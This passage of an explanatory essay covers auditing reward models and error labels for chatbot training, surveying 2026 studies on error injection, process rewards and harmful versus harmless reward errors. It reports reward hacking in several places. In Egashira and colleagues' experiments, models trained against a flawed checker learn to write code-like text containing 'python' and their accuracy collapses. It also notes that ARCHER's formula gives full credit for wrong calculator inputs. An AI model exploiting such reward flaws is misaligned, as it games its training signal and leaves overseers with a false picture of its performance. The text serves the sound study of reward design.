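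Without rewriting any answers, the team can compare the average scores of two groups in the audit sample: 72 answers with only a factual error and 48 with a factual error and bad style. The badly written answers may also differ in other ways, such as length, so this comparison isolates the effect of style less precisely than rewriting does. But the errors are real, and that matters because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models detect factual errors more easily when researchers have told a model to make them.

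A judge's accuracy can also depend on the kind of artificial error. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judgments of computer-checkable proofs, one judge was right on 94% of the cases made by inserting Python code but only 20% of those made with natural-language justifications. A team should therefore test several kinds of style fault. The benchmark's ranking of models stabilised at about 250 pairs, which suggests that this is a reasonable sample size. If the difference between the two style penalties had a standard deviation of 2 points, 250 sets of answers would give a margin of error of about 0.25 points.

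### Injecting known errors into reasoning

Researchers have automated error injection for step-by-step solutions, inserting a known type of error at a known step. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start with a chain of logical steps verified by a symbolic prover, a program that checks deductions. They corrupt one step, for example by treating "exactly one of these is true" as "both or neither", and recompute the steps after it. For most error types, they then use the prover to test whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, and reject the example if it does.

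Chi and Wang's training set has 20,000 examples covering 11 error types. They chose how many examples of each type to include, from 571 to 3,610, so no annotator's habits can distort these counts. They also tested several language models on 100 corrupted chains. The best, Gemini 3.1, classified 94% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of the chains. The main limitation is that the errors come from templates for formal logic, which don't cover everything that goes wrong in ordinary answers.

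*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to insert an error into ordinary maths solutions and carry its effect through to the end. The error can be a miscalculation, a logical error, a departure from the goal or a contradiction of an earlier step. The model then analyses the altered step and has to try again if its verdict doesn't match the correct label. This check is weaker than a prover's because, if the label only records that the model tried to insert an error and the altered step happens to be valid, the model has to find fault with a correct step.

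Both methods insert one error per solution, so a team testing for masking would also need solutions with two.

### Comparing a person's label with the largest penalty

A team can also check a reward system against people's diagnoses of real failures, as Dixit and colleagues do with ARCHER, which trains small language models to solve maths problems with a calculator. Its reward has four main parts, weighted 2 for a correct answer, 1 for calculator use, 0.5 for an orderly process and 0.25 for resemblance to a reference solution.

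In the audit, a person gives each run a primary error label for the earliest dominant cause, and sometimes adds a secondary label. The reward matches the person's judgment if its "largest meaningful penalty" fits the primary label. Dixit and colleagues use disagreements to adjust the reward, but they don't report an agreement rate.

The comparison can mislead when two penalties are close. Suppose one of a run's two calculator calls divides by zero, and the model then answers too early. Leaving aside whether the answer is correct, the paper's formulas deduct 0.30 points for the failed call and 0.25 for the early answer. If the person's primary label is "wrong tool input", the audit finds agreement. If the model also skips its verification step, the process penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.35 and the audit finds disagreement, even though the penalty for the failed call hasn't changed. The audit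 would also have found agreement in the first case if the reward had ignored the early answer.

A wrong answer loses 2 points, more than the combined penalties for the other three parts can reach, so the answer penalty is always the largest unless the audit excludes it. The paper doesn't define "meaningful", so it isn't clear when the audit would exclude it.

A better audit would compare each error a person marked with the reward's penalty for that error. For ARCHER, this would reveal that a model can add the wrong numbers on the calculator and still get full credit for calculator use, because the reward formula only checks that the recorded result matches the submitted calculation.

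### Reward errors that do no harm

A reward model can fail all of these tests and still train a good chatbot. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which wrong rewards matter. Reinforcement learning generally makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the chatbot's average for that prompt, and it affects answers that are already common the most. A wrong reward is therefore mostly harmless if the answer still scores below average, or if the chatbot almost never gives that answer.

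By this reasoning, masking would do little harm on a typical prompt in the chatbot example. Every answer with a masked error gets −2 or −3, which is below the average recorded reward of about −1.6. Training therefore discourages all of these answers, though less strongly than it should.

A hard question can be different. Suppose the chatbot usually gets the facts wrong:

| Errors in the answer | Share of answers | Recorded reward | Reward if every error counts |
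|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 60% | −3 | −3 |
| Factual error and bad style | 35% | −3 | −5 |
| Missed instruction and bad style | 4% | −2 | −4 |
| None | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −2.93 | −3.71 |

An answer that misses an instruction and has bad style scores 0.93 points above average under the recorded rewards, so training encourages it. If every error counted, it would score 0.29 points below average. It is also four times as common as a flawless answer at the start of training, so the chatbot may learn to favour it before it learns to favour the flawless one. Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with one prompt, this intermediate stage can last arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

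By the same mechanism, some wrong rewards help. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1 point, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The model first settled on the mediocre answer. When the researchers wrongly gave that answer −1 as well, the model moved straight to the best one.

They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two extra instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one. Giving a point only when the model followed both could teach it both.

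Half points require a separate label for each instruction, while the all-or-nothing reward requires only a label for whether there was any error. More detailed labels therefore don't guarantee better training. But under all-or-nothing rewards, a model that almost never follows both instructions gets almost no reward to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite research that started with partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards.

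### Reward errors that ruin training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make certain mistakes. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format, and training was only slower. Accepting certain wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted nearly right answers, progress stopped early because almost every answer earned the reward after about 50 training steps.

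In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write code-like text with arbitrary results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" limited their progress but didn't cause the same collapse. The checker's overall error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes, so a low masked share doesn't guarantee safety either.

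Masking resembles the second kind of mistake because it makes rewards predictably too high. It should be less dangerous than these checkers, which gave wrong answers full marks, because an answer with a masked error still loses points for the error that was recorded.

### Counting the trained model's errors

Tests of the reward model don't predict the results of training well. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train each of four language models. They designed an accuracy measure that ignores ranking mistakes unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

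The last test is therefore the chatbot's own error rates. The team collects 500 answers to the same prompts from before and after training, mixes them so that annotators can't tell which are which, and asks for a yes or no on every category. It should count bad style separately in accurate and inaccurate answers. Before training, the rate in the example was 40% in both groups. The results afterwards might be:

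| Answers after training | Number | With bad style | Rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a factual error | 75 | 30 | 40% | 11 points |
| Without a factual error | 425 | 43 | 10% | 3 points |

Style would have improved only in the answers where the labels could penalise bad style. The old form would not record bad style in any of the 30 badly written answers in the first row, so a team using it for this test would miss the problem.

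Inaccurate answers may also come from harder prompts, where good style is harder to learn. To rule this out, the team can train a second chatbot with a reward model that treats the masked labels as unknown, and count its errors the same way. If about 20% of answers have an error, a difference of less than 5 percentage points between two samples of 500 answers could be chance. If the team finds no larger difference in any category it cares about, it has little reason to pay for a more detailed form.
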